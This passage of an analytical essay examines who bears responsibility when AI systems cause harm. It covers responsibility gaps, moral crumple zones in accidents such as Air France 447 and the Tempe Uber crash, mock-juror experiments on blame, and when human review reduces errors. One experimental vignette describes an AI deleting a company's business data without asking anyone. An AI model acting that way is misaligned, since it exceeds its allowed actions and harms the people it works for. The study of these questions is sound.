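*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) gives a medical example. A radiologist thinks that a patient's tumour may be malignant. An AI system, which is more accurate than he is at diagnosing malignancy, reports with high confidence that the tumour is benign. He has perhaps disagreed with it several times before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. Without the system, he would have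 trusted his own judgement and been right.

The radiologist had plenty of control, since he only had to recommend the biopsy, but he lacked knowledge. He knew the system was sometimes wrong, but not that it was wrong about this patient, and it gave no reasons he could examine. It is hard to say that he should have known. Suppose the system was right in nine of their last ten disagreements. If he had overruled it every time, he would have made nine mistakes. Lang and colleagues conclude that opaque medical systems create responsibility gaps.

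This radiologist may still be to blame. If the system is right in nine disagreements out of ten, there is still roughly a one in ten chance that the tumour is malignant, and a needless biopsy usually does far less harm than an untreated cancer. He should have considered how much harm each mistake would do, as well as who was more likely to be right. The argument for a responsibility gap is stronger if the system is right 999 times in 1,000, or if the biopsy is itself dangerous. It is much weaker in Frances Walter's case, because the medical director did not need to understand nH Predict to read in her notes that she was in severe pain.

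### The problem of many hands

Harm can also seem to be no one's fault because many people are each slightly at fault. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in 1980, writing about public officials, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, illustrate it with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the designers had made the ship unstable and left out lights it needed. It is hard to blame any one of them for the whole disaster.

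Harm that involves a human decision can result from several people's faults or from no one's. Suppose a developer tests a diagnostic tool on too few elderly patients, a hospital skips its own trial, a manager cuts the time for each review from ten minutes to eight, and a physician skims a file. An investigator who looked hard enough would find all four faults. But if a radiologist and everyone behind his AI system acted reasonably, an investigator would find none. In a true responsibility gap, no one is responsible. Lauwaert and Oimann describe the problem of many hands as one of knowledge, because people are responsible but we struggle to work out who is responsible for what.

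An organisation has a motive to present many small faults as a responsibility gap, because it is often the one that let them accumulate. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) discusses a related practice that Rubel and colleagues call *agency laundering*, in which someone obscures their part in an outcome by handing the decision to something else. Their example is Facebook, which cited the complexity of its recommendation system when it denied responsibility for enabling antisemitic advertising, although it controlled the system and earned money from the advertisements. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, whereas his original article described a blameless lift manufacturer.

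### Do existing practices suffice?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher summarises part of the argument as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to a responsible person, there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fit target for blame either, then we were wrong to demand a culprit. Someone who loses a house to lightning may be angry, but the lack of anyone to blame is not a responsibility gap.

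This is persuasive about blame, but people also want other things after a harm. Danaher cites a 2020 report for the European Commission on driverless vehicles that distinguishes a culpability gap, where nobody is to blame, from an accountability gap, where nobody gives a public account, and a compensation gap, where nobody pays. The family of the radiologist's patient might have nobody to blame and still need an explanation and money.

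Tigard also points out that we routinely hold one another responsible, even though people often act with poor knowledge and incomplete control. *Find the Gap* agrees but says he does not explain clearly what justifies these practices. One explanation, drawing on the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, is that holding people responsible helps them become more responsible. That would justify blaming a physician who skims files, because blame might teach the physician to read them. It is harder to see what blame would teach a radiologist who had good reason to defer to an AI system, except to distrust a system that is usually right.

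A practice can also be mistaken. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, imagine that most people began to hold young children morally responsible. It would be absurd to conclude that the children had become responsible. Philosophers who think that responsibility depends on our practices usually reply that a reaction must also be fitting. But then Tigard cannot rely on the practices alone. If hospitals got used to blaming whoever signed the report, we would still have to ask whether that person deserved it.

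### Could a gap be welcome?

Danaher accepts that AI can create responsibility gaps and argues that some are welcome when a choice is tragic, meaning that two obligations conflict and neither clearly outweighs the other. Suppose a doctor has two dying patients, one aged 80 and one aged 50, and can save only one. She can persuade herself that the choice is not really tragic, choose and live with the guilt, or leave the choice to someone else, who then bears the distress. A machine feels no distress, so giving it the choice could spare everyone, but only if we do not then trace responsibility back to a human. Danaher limits his argument to such choices and to reliable systems, and warns that people who delegate too much may lose some of their capacity for moral judgement.

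The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that people who delegate a decision keep all their responsibility for the result. In his view, hospital managers who let a machine divide up a budget are as responsible as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that delegating a choice can be blameless even when making it could not be, as when people in a moral conflict turn to an arbitrator. He also thinks it is often unfair to hold anyone responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice, so delegation need not remove any responsibility that ought to exist.

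Either way, most of the benefit disappears if a person still has to make the final decision. A doctor who must approve the machine's choice between her two patients has to face the choice again, and may feel just as guilty about a result she had less part in reaching. Danaher's argument is therefore a reason to leave the reviewer out of such decisions. It does not excuse an insurer that stops paying for care a patient qualifies for, because that decision has a right answer. Danaher acknowledges that people may pass off ordinary decisions as tragic ones, and wants open discussion before anyone delegates them.

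### Too many responsible people

Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2025), argues that the real difficulty is that so many people are responsible. He is concerned with answerability, not blame. He holds that a person must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and already had a duty to guard against that type of harm. Kiener calls this *strict moral answerability* because it does not require fault.

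Kiener's main example comes from Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has taken every care runs over a child through sheer bad luck. He is not to blame, but it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an acknowledgement of his part in it and an account of the care he took. His argument uses the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when we fail to act on it. A parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today, and did not, should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. In the same way, the driver's duty to protect pedestrians still requires things of him after the accident, including answering for it.

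Strict moral answerability is milder than *strict liability*, which is legal liability that doesn't require fault. The lorry driver can avoid blame by showing that he was careful. He still has to answer for the harm, but he may only need to say that he did his best and failed.

Many people meet Kiener's conditions when an AI system does harm. He imagines a self-driving car whose software speeds up when it detects clear road, but sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear road. The owner has fitted efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. The car crashes because of the software and the tyres together, though neither alone would have caused the crash. The engineer and the owner must both answer for it, and so must the testers, interface designers and others who contributed, however little. A reviewer who approved a harmful output would also have to answer for the harm, but a colleague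 who would have approved it and never got the chance would not, because the colleague did not contribute.

Kiener admits that this abundance is itself a problem, because in practice we cannot hold everyone to account, and singling out a few people would be "arbitrary and unjust".

Critics can say that Kiener has changed the subject, because ten people can owe an explanation without any of them being to blame. Kiener replies that a gap exists only where responsibility is both absent and needed. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, for example, but this leaves no gap because nobody needs to be. Defenders of the gap therefore have to show why we would still need blame if people reliably answered for the harm they helped to cause. Zargar and Babaii, in *Responsibility Gap in AI*, object that this argument relies on too thin a notion of responsibility. They think responsibility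 combines answerability with other elements such as accountability.

Kiener has the stronger argument, at least where everyone took proper care. In such a case, blame could not improve anyone's conduct, and an insurance fund could compensate the family without anyone being found at fault. Where an inquiry does find fault, he allows blame. So gaps in blame probably exist but matter less than Matthias and Sparrow feared, provided that people actually answer for the harm. That condition is demanding, and according to hospital staff, naviHealth did not meet it.

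### Is it fair to a reviewer who did not choose the system?

Baum and colleagues, including Kiener, argue that strict answerability rests on an earlier chance to take precautions. Their example is the head of a research group who has an AI agent manage her correspondence. She decides in advance which messages it may answer, what it must keep confidential and when it must ask her. If the agent sent unpublished results to a journalist, she would owe her collaborators an explanation even if her instructions had been careful.

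Most reviewers have had far less opportunity than that. A coordinator at naviHealth did not choose nH Predict or set the caseload. A coordinator who referred a case for denial still meets Kiener's conditions, because they contributed to the outcome and their job includes looking after the patient's interests. But if people must answer because they had an earlier chance to take precautions, the coordinator has much less to answer for than the executives who made the tool part of the job.

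Consent might make the arrangement fairer. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that a person could agree in advance to take responsibility for what a machine does, in exchange for the prestige of an office. That may be a reasonable bargain for a general, but a coordinator gets little prestige and may have had to accept the tool or find another job.

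Lang and colleagues instead want clinicians, hospitals, programmers and the companies that employ them to volunteer for some responsibility, even for harm that is not strictly their fault. This makes it less likely that one person will bear all of it. But a hospital can pressure its radiologists to volunteer much more easily than they can pressure the hospital or the developer.

Kiener's own account suggests a fairer division, because he holds that people's specific duties depend on their role and expertise. It is reasonable to ask reviewers what they read, what they thought and why they accepted the output, since those things were largely up to them, but not why the system was wrong or why they had eight minutes for each file. The radiologist would owe the family an honest account of his disagreement with the system and his reasons for deferring. The hospital would have to explain why it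 adopted the system and what it told its radiologists to do when they disagreed with the output, and the developer would have to explain what it knew about the errors. Fairness also depends on what happens to people who answer. Explaining a decision to a grieving family is hard but bearable, and some radiologists would want to do it, but it is a much heavier demand if the hospital then treats the explanation as a confession.

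## Why does blame fall on the person nearest the failure?

A reviewer may owe only an explanation for a harm but still be blamed for it. After an accident involving automation, reporters and officials often look first at the person at the controls, even if that person could do little to prevent it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared such people to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the passengers, except that they protect the system's reputation.

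Elish thinks this is more than ordinary scapegoating because nobody needs to plan it. The design of the controls, the rules about who is in charge and the first news reports can together make the technology look faultless and the operator look at fault.

### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were clearing a clogged pipe when they accidentally cut off part of the reactor's cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve then jammed open and water drained away. The backup supply failed because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier.

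The operators in the control room knew something was wrong, but their instruments misled them. No indicator showed that the valves were closed, and no gauge directly measured the cooling water. The operators estimated it from a separate tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

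Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission found problems throughout the plant's management and recommended better control rooms, but it also wrote early in its report that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. But managers had kept the reactor running for weeks with the clogging problem, and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Those were human failures too, although "human error" in accident reports usually means an operator's error.

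### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the tubes that measured the airspeed of an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Without a speed reading, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, but one of the two junior pilots raised it. The other tried to take over, but neither could feel through the controls what his colleague was doing.

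The stall warning added to the confusion. The wings should have met the air at an angle of about 3 degrees, and a stall begins at about 10. When the angle reached 41 degrees, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid again and the warning restarted. The aircraft hit the ocean four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board.

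These pilots had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, and for the first minute or so they could have recovered quite easily. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft and had little practice flying by hand. Airbus knew that the tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. The official investigators listed poor training and confusing feedback among the causes, while American headlines focused on the pilots.

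Elish argues that aviation rules encourage blaming the pilot. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft. Under American certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If it does so in an emergency, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reached a very different verdict, convicting Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and fining each €225,000, the maximum. Gulf News' *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Rio-Paris crash* reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible". The court found that Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and failed to inform crews properly, and that Air France had failed to train its pilots. A lower court had acquitted both companies in April 2023.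 According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), it found some "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash. The presiding appeal judge said the lower court had ignored the causal chain in which the pilots acted. Both companies said they would appeal, and Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) confirms that its case is going to the Court of Cassation, so the conviction is not final.

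The appeal court treated the pilots' mistakes as a result of the companies' actions, much as courts in other cases have refused to let a mistaken or foreseeable choice relieve the person who prompted it. The word "solely" is harder to defend, because if responsibility has no fixed total, the companies could be fully to blame even if a pilot was also at fault. The pilots died in the crash, so they could not argue over their share. One victim's father was outraged that no executive had been held to account.

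Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, before investigators have finished. None formed around the technicians who operated the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine. Its faulty software gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, while the screen indicated that the machine had not delivered the dose. The press blamed the computer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced them to the manufacturer. The technicians also could not have known that anything was wrong unless patients complained of pain.

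### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. Two months later, federal investigators said in a preliminary report that the software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but this was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

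By then the local police chief had told a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and that the driver might face charges. Video from inside the car showed her looking down until just before the impact, and police later concluded that she had been streaming a television programme on her phone. Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they would not charge Uber. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. In their final report, in 2019, the investigators named her distraction as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers.

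The driver could see the road and could have braked, so she had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly. Pilots' attention generally declines as automation increases, and someone watching a machine that rarely needs intervention is poorly prepared when it does. Uber had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, which left nobody to notice if the driver stopped watching.

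### Scapegoat or negligent reviewer?

The obvious objection to Elish is that some operators really are at fault, as the driver in Tempe partly was. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery applies this objection to strict liability for manufacturers, which he finds harder to accept when the human operator may have been negligent. He also calls Elish's evidence anecdotal. Three famous accidents cannot show how often operators take more blame than they deserve.

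In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason recommended a *substitution test* for such cases. If an equally qualified person in the individual's place, with the same training, information and time, would probably have made the same mistake, there is little reason to blame the individual. Most crews with the gauges at Three Mile Island would probably have misjudged the water level, so by this test those operators deserve little blame.

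In Tempe, the result depends on when the substitute takes the seat. An alert driver who took over a minute before the crash would probably have braked. But if a hundred people each spent months alone in that seat, many of them would stop watching the road properly, and Uber should have expected that. The driver was also streaming a programme, which goes beyond the inattention that affects nearly everyone, and she must have known it was wrong. She seems to have been negligent, and so does Uber, for leaving so much to her attention.

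The same test works for a reviewer who reads files. We can ask whether the file contained evidence of the error, whether the reviewer had time to read it, and whether the reviewer could refuse the output without being punished. The first question counts against the medical director in Frances Walter's case, because Walter's notes recorded severe pain. A care coordinator working under the 1 per cent target has a much better excuse, because the coordinator could be punished for refusing the output.

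A negligent reviewer can still be a scapegoat if no one has examined the deployer and the developer as closely. Even if the driver in Tempe had been watching the road and had braked in time, Uber's software would still have misread a pedestrian, and the company would still have switched off the Volvo's emergency braking. Those faults do not depend on what the driver was doing, so her negligence does not excuse them.

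### Blame after a handover

Avery tested whether people blame an operator more because the other party was a machine, which accident histories cannot show. The participants were American adults eligible for jury service. In the first experiment, 30 participants read 16 accident reports in which a car's AI told the driver to take over before a crash. The reports varied in how much recent practice the driver had, how difficult the situation was, and how long the driver had been in control. Participants rated who was at fault from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), with 50 meaning both equally.

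The average rating was 12.5, and every report averaged below 28. Avery repeated the experiment with two new groups of 30, replacing the AI on the scale with its developers (average 12.5) and then with the company that made it (15.4). Another 35 people each read one report and answered questions about fault, blame, cause and legal liability, and again they mostly chose the driver. They also leaned towards the view that the driver's behaviour superseded any negligence by the AI or the people behind it, which in law is the argument from the intervening agent.

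Avery calls this tendency *fumble bias*, after a player who drops the ball. The car experiments alone do not establish a bias. Some of the drivers had been in control for at least half an hour when they crashed, so it is reasonable to blame them. The experiments also included no comparison with a human who handed over control.

Avery's next experiment, with 130 people, included that comparison and had a human make the final decision. A judge had to set bail for a 26-year-old Black man charged with assault and battery. Half the participants read that an AI had recommended $40,000, and the other half read that a human expert had. About $5,000 would have been more usual. The judge followed the recommendation, and the man spent a long time in jail before the charges were dismissed. Auditors later suspected racial bias. All participants read that the judge was ultimately responsible, that the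 recommendation could be only one factor in the decision, and that judges rarely departed from it.

When the recommendation came from an AI, the average rating was 37.6, on a scale where 0 meant that only the judge was at fault. When it came from a human expert, the average was 46.8, which was statistically indistinguishable from equal blame. Replacing the expert with an AI moved about nine points of fault onto the judge, although the judge did the same thing in both cases.

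In a final experiment, 80 people read the AI version of the story, and half of them also read about research showing that handovers put the recipient at a disadvantage. This raised the average from 38.3 to 49.4, close to equal blame. Lawyers could present the same research to real juries. But the text told participants that handovers set people up to fail, so some may have given the answer it suggested. Opinions also varied more in the informed group, and Avery suggests that some people may have blamed the judge more once they knew how badly people perform after a handover.

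### Working with an AI instead of a colleague

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found a similar shift when neither team member handed over to the other. In four experiments, participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans, where the second member was either an AI system or another employee. An internal investigation found that the team had made an error but did not identify which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100. In some versions they imagined being on the team, and in others they judged somebody else.

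| Study | Participants | Person judged | Error | Responsibility when paired with AI | Responsibility when paired with a colleague | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Self | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 602 (both rows) | Another employee | Falsified client finances | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2 | | Another employee | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
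| 3 | 296 | Self | Loans that clients could not afford | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 601 (both rows) | Another employee | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 | | Self | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

People judged the human to be 7 to 13 points more responsible when paired with an AI. (The paper's summary table gives the largest gap as 14 points, but the paper's other figures fit 13.) The gap was about as large when people judged themselves as when they judged somebody else, which is surprising because people usually try to avoid blame. It was also nearly the same whether the team had falsified clients' finances or just mixed up some file numbers.

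Nyilasy and colleagues think people see an AI as less free to choose, because others set its goals and limits, and so assume the human was in charge. In the second study, participants did rate the human as much more autonomous when paired with an AI than when paired with a colleague. In the researchers' statistical analysis, this difference accounted for 5.3 points of an average 12.2-point effect. But the researchers measured autonomy and responsibility in the same questionnaire, after the same story, so the analysis cannot establish that one caused the other.

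Avery has a different explanation. In the bail experiment, people attributed more fault to parties they considered more capable of moral judgement, and the AI scored far below the judge and the expert. However, that comparison pooled humans with an AI, so it could just reflect people rating the AI low on both fault and capacity for moral judgement. In their fourth study, Nyilasy and colleagues asked whether the second team member could tell right from wrong, understand feelings, remember and plan. The answers did not explain the shift in responsibility. Perceived autonomy looks like the better explanation so far, though it rests on one study.

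It is also debatable whether the shift is a mistake. Nyilasy and colleagues say that people had no reason to depart from an equal split. But if an AI system cannot be to blame, as most philosophers think, giving it half the responsibility is odd too. Part of its share should go to the developer and the bank that deployed it, but participants could choose only between the two team members. Anyone who thought the AI had erred and that its makers should answer for it could not say so.

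The experiments have other limits. All four concern loan processing, the researchers did not register their plans in advance, and participants faced no consequences for how they assigned responsibility on a slider. An employee who accepts 59 per cent of the responsibility in an online survey might accept much less in front of a manager.

### In, on and out of the loop

*In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymised abstract posted on a Utrecht University website for a 2026 conference, reports two experiments with 780 people that avoided the forced choice by naming four parties who might be responsible. Participants considered a case in which a hospital's AI triage system wrongly classified a patient as low priority and the patient died. They judged the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

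In the first experiment, 260 people read one of three versions, in which the nurse was in the loop, on the loop, or out of the loop (with no part in decisions once the system was running). Ratings of the AI were practically the same in all three. Ratings of the nurse hardly differed between the first two versions but changed greatly in the third. Ratings of the IT staff and the board also changed in the third, though less, presumably because they had chosen to run the system without a nurse.

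People cared whether a nurse could have stopped the error, but not whether she had approved it. That makes some sense, since in both cases she could have prevented the death. But it is harsh on a nurse watching a busy system, who may never have looked at the patient's case. The finding also suggests that a hospital cannot protect a nurse from blame just by moving her from approving decisions (in the loop) to monitoring the system (on the loop).

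The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the triage system was under *meaningful human control*. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two requirements for such control in 2018. The system must respond to the reasons that the relevant people consider decisive, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands its abilities, limits and likely effects. Whether the triage system met these requirements affected ratings of the IT staff and the board but had no detectable effect on ratings of the nurse.

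This is probably the most direct experimental evidence for a moral crumple zone, because people judged the nurse about the same whether or not the system was under meaningful control. It also shows that people can blame those higher up without excusing the nurse, as Zimmerman's view of shared responsibility would allow. But these results come from one story about one hospital, and the quality of control explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3 per cent for the board, after accounting for the other factors.

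### What happens to blame for the AI?

A court cannot make an AI system pay, so jurors who blame one have to assign that blame to someone else. To study where the blame goes, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and trained them to look for a lack of care, a causal contribution and foreseeable harm. Each juror judged two of four stories: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a deletion of business data. The jurors divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself.

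Of the 190 jurors who passed the attention check for both stories, 69, or 36 per cent, gave the AI some fault in at least one. Jurors faulted the AI in about 38 per cent of answers on the manuscript and the data loss, where the deployer had also contributed to the harm, but in only 16 per cent of those on the kidnapping and 10 per cent of those on the diet. One juror gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault for deleting data without asking anyone. Another gave it 20 per cent for revealing the manuscript, but thought the deployer should have taught it not to. People who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day were hardly more likely to blame the AI.

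Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the deployer and the user. The researchers call it *blame leakage* when the AI's share goes to the victim or the user instead of the deployer.

They measured it in two ways. The *absolute* measure compares a juror's second answer with one in which the deployer takes the AI's whole share. The *proportional* measure compares it with one in which everyone's share grows by the same factor. If a juror first gave the AI *a* per cent and another party *s* per cent, that party's proportional share is 100*s*/(100 − *a*). Three jurors began with the same division of fault for the manuscript, 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI, but ended up with very different ones:

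| What the juror did with the AI's 15 per cent | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the deployer | 10 | 55 | 35 |
| Raised every share in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 |
| Moved extra fault to the victim and the user | 25 | 30 | 45 |

The second juror's answer counts as leakage only on the absolute measure, while the third juror's counts on both the absolute and proportional measures. The third juror even reduced the deployer's share from 40 to 30 per cent after learning that the AI could not be at fault.

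Jurors gave the AI some fault in 97 answers. On the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of them (73 per cent), to the user alone in 31, the victim alone in 23 and both in 17. On the proportional measure, which leaves out two answers that gave the AI all the fault, blame leaked in 26 of 95 (27 per cent), to the user alone in 13, the victim alone in 10 and both in 3. Both measures excluded changes of up to one percentage point or a tenth of the AI's original share, whichever was larger.

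The 73 per cent figure includes jurors who kept everyone else's relative shares the same, which is how American courts often divide the share of someone who cannot pay. The figure counts as leakage only if we think the deployer should answer for everything its AI does, as an employer answers for an employee. Nguyen and colleagues make a good case for that view without fully committing to it. One juror gave a short version: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

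The 27 per cent figure is better evidence that jurors moved extra blame onto the user or the victim. But in another 26 answers, neither took on more than a small part of the AI's share, so most of it went to the deployer. People evidently disagree about who should be held responsible for an AI. Some jurors may also have changed their answers just because they reconsidered, since the study had no comparison group that answered the same question twice. In a third phase, jurors saw how their percentages would translate into money, but they rarely changed their findings enough to alter who had to pay.

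It matters that blame spreads to victims, because they usually aren't reviewers and may just be the nearest people left to blame. Elish noticed something similar in the accident reports that Google published for its self-driving cars between 2015 and 2017, which attributed almost every collision to a human driver. Many were rear-end collisions. If the test cars drove more cautiously than other drivers expected, they may have helped cause accidents that those drivers were blamed for.

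### When do people blame the machine?

In other experiments, people readily blamed machines, sometimes more than they blamed humans. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Franklin and colleagues in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. They also cite a 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues, in which people blamed the automated driver less than the human when the two shared a car and both made mistakes. These results are compatible, because people can hold a machine to a higher standard when they judge its driving on its own and still blame the human more when the two share the driving.

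Whether people seem to shift blame onto an AI also depends on the comparison. In the first study by Nyilasy and colleagues, people who imagined working with an AI gave it 52.2 per cent of the responsibility and themselves 47.8 per cent. A human colleague would have received 59.2 per cent. People therefore blamed the AI slightly more than themselves, but they took more responsibility than they would have with a human colleague.

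Results also depend on the answer format. On Avery's main scales and those of Nyilasy and colleagues, participants could blame one party more only by blaming another less, so any reluctance to blame a machine raised the human's score. In the triage experiments, participants could rate the board as more responsible without rating the nurse as less so. People asked how wrong an action was, or how angry it makes them, may express a lot of hostility towards an AI that they would never make legally liable. The AI also did more in some stories than in others, and it is easier to blame a system that deletes a company's files without asking than one that makes a recommendation to a judge.

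For a reviewer, the most important difference between experiments and real accidents may be who is on the list of parties to blame. The researcher decides that in an experiment, but after a real accident, prosecutors, lawyers and reporters mostly do. In Tempe, prosecutors ruled out charges against Uber and then pursued the driver, so the criminal court had only her conduct to judge. The nH Predict lawsuit names no reviewer, so a jury could not make a medical director pay even if it blamed the director.

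## What are the arguments that a human decision-maker makes an AI system less harmful?

Since reviewers may end up taking the blame for a system's mistakes, there should be a good reason to have them. People who want a human in the loop give several reasons, but according to *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), policymakers who require one rarely say what they want that person to do. The three American law professors describe nine roles for a reviewer, including correcting the system, acting as a backstop if it fails, slowing it down, giving reasons for its decisions, protecting the dignity of the people it affects, and answering for the result.

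The other three roles have less to do with preventing harm. Sometimes the person is there to show that somebody has done something about the risks, to preserve a job, or to help people use the system, as a tax adviser does by entering a client's details into software. Preserving jobs can increase harm if, for example, doctors kept in the process injure more patients than the system would alone.

### Correcting errors

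The most familiar argument is that a person will catch the system's mistakes. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. It sent questionnaires to suspects' mailboxes, which many of them did not check. If they didn't answer, it charged them with fraud without any human involvement and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so human review may not explain the whole difference, and reviewers still let many false accusations through. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

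A reviewer can make an AI system's decisions worse by replacing a correct output with a wrong one. Crootof and colleagues describe a version of the mistake of assuming that a reviewer can only help. They call it the *MABA-MABA trap*, after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Because people are flexible and algorithms are consistent, policymakers assume that the two together will be both flexible and consistent.

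A simple formula shows when review reduces errors. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The errors left after review are the ones the reviewer missed, *e*(1 − *d*), plus the ones the reviewer introduced, (1 − *e*)*f*:

error rate after review = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

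Without review, the error rate is *e*. Review therefore helps only if *e* × *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, which means that the reviewer removes more errors than they add. Three invented cases show how easily the result can change:

| System's error rate (*e*) | Errors caught (*d*) | Correct outputs overridden (*f*) | Errors removed per 1,000 outputs | Errors added per 1,000 outputs | Error rate after review |
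|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 5% | 60 | 45 | 8.5% |
| 2% | 60% | 5% | 12 | 49 | 5.7% |
| 10% | 20% | 5% | 20 | 45 | 12.5% |

The reviewer in the first row reduces errors somewhat. In the second row, the same reviewer almost triples the error rate, because a better system leaves fewer errors to find and more correct outputs to spoil. This reviewer reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than about 7.7 per cent of the time (*f*/(*d* + *f*)). So a deployer could improve its system, keep the same reviewer and end up with more errors than if it had removed the reviewer. A reviewer who noticed the improvement might override the system less often, which would lower *f* but probably *d* as well. The reviewer in the third row misses so many errors that review helps only if the system is wrong more than 20 per cent of the time.

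Besides being willing to disagree, a useful reviewer must be able to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and must have the time to do so and the authority to change the result. Someone who overrides outputs at random rejects wrong and right ones at the same rate (*d* = *f*), so their review helps only if the system is wrong more than half the time. If there are more than two options, the reviewer must also find the right one, because a doctor who replaces one wrong dose with another has not corrected the error.

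A human reviewer helps if they know something that the system does not. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) cites a system that classified pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. These patients had done well because doctors gave them much better care, but the system had learned only that they did well. A doctor who knew about the extra care could see that withdrawing it would be dangerous.

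### When some errors are worse than others

The formula counts every error equally. To allow for unequal harm, let *M* be the average harm of a system error that nobody corrects and *W* the average harm of a wrong override. Review then reduces expected harm if *e* × *d* × *M* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f* × *W*.

Suppose a diagnostic tool labels 1,000 skin lesions as benign and is wrong about 20 of them. The reviewer in the second row finds 12 of the missed cancers and orders 49 needless biopsies. Review therefore increases the total number of errors, but it is still worthwhile if a missed cancer does more than about four times as much harm as a needless biopsy, which it surely does.

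A reviewer can also reduce errors while increasing harm. Suppose an insurer's system recommends paying for 1,000 nursing-home stays, 100 of which are unnecessary. The reviewer in the first row stops 60 unnecessary payments but also cuts off 45 patients who need care. This reduces errors from 100 to 85, but increases harm if wrongly losing care is over a third worse than an unnecessary payment. The insurer and a patient could agree on all the figures but disagree about whether the reviewer made the system less harmful, because they weigh the two kinds of error differently.

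Crootof and colleagues point out that the two kinds of error are linked. Someone who tries to catch more cancers will usually raise more false alarms. Reviewers therefore need to know which error is worse, and it may be wise to let them override the system only in the safer direction. Officially, naviHealth's care coordinators had roughly this power, since they could not deny care.

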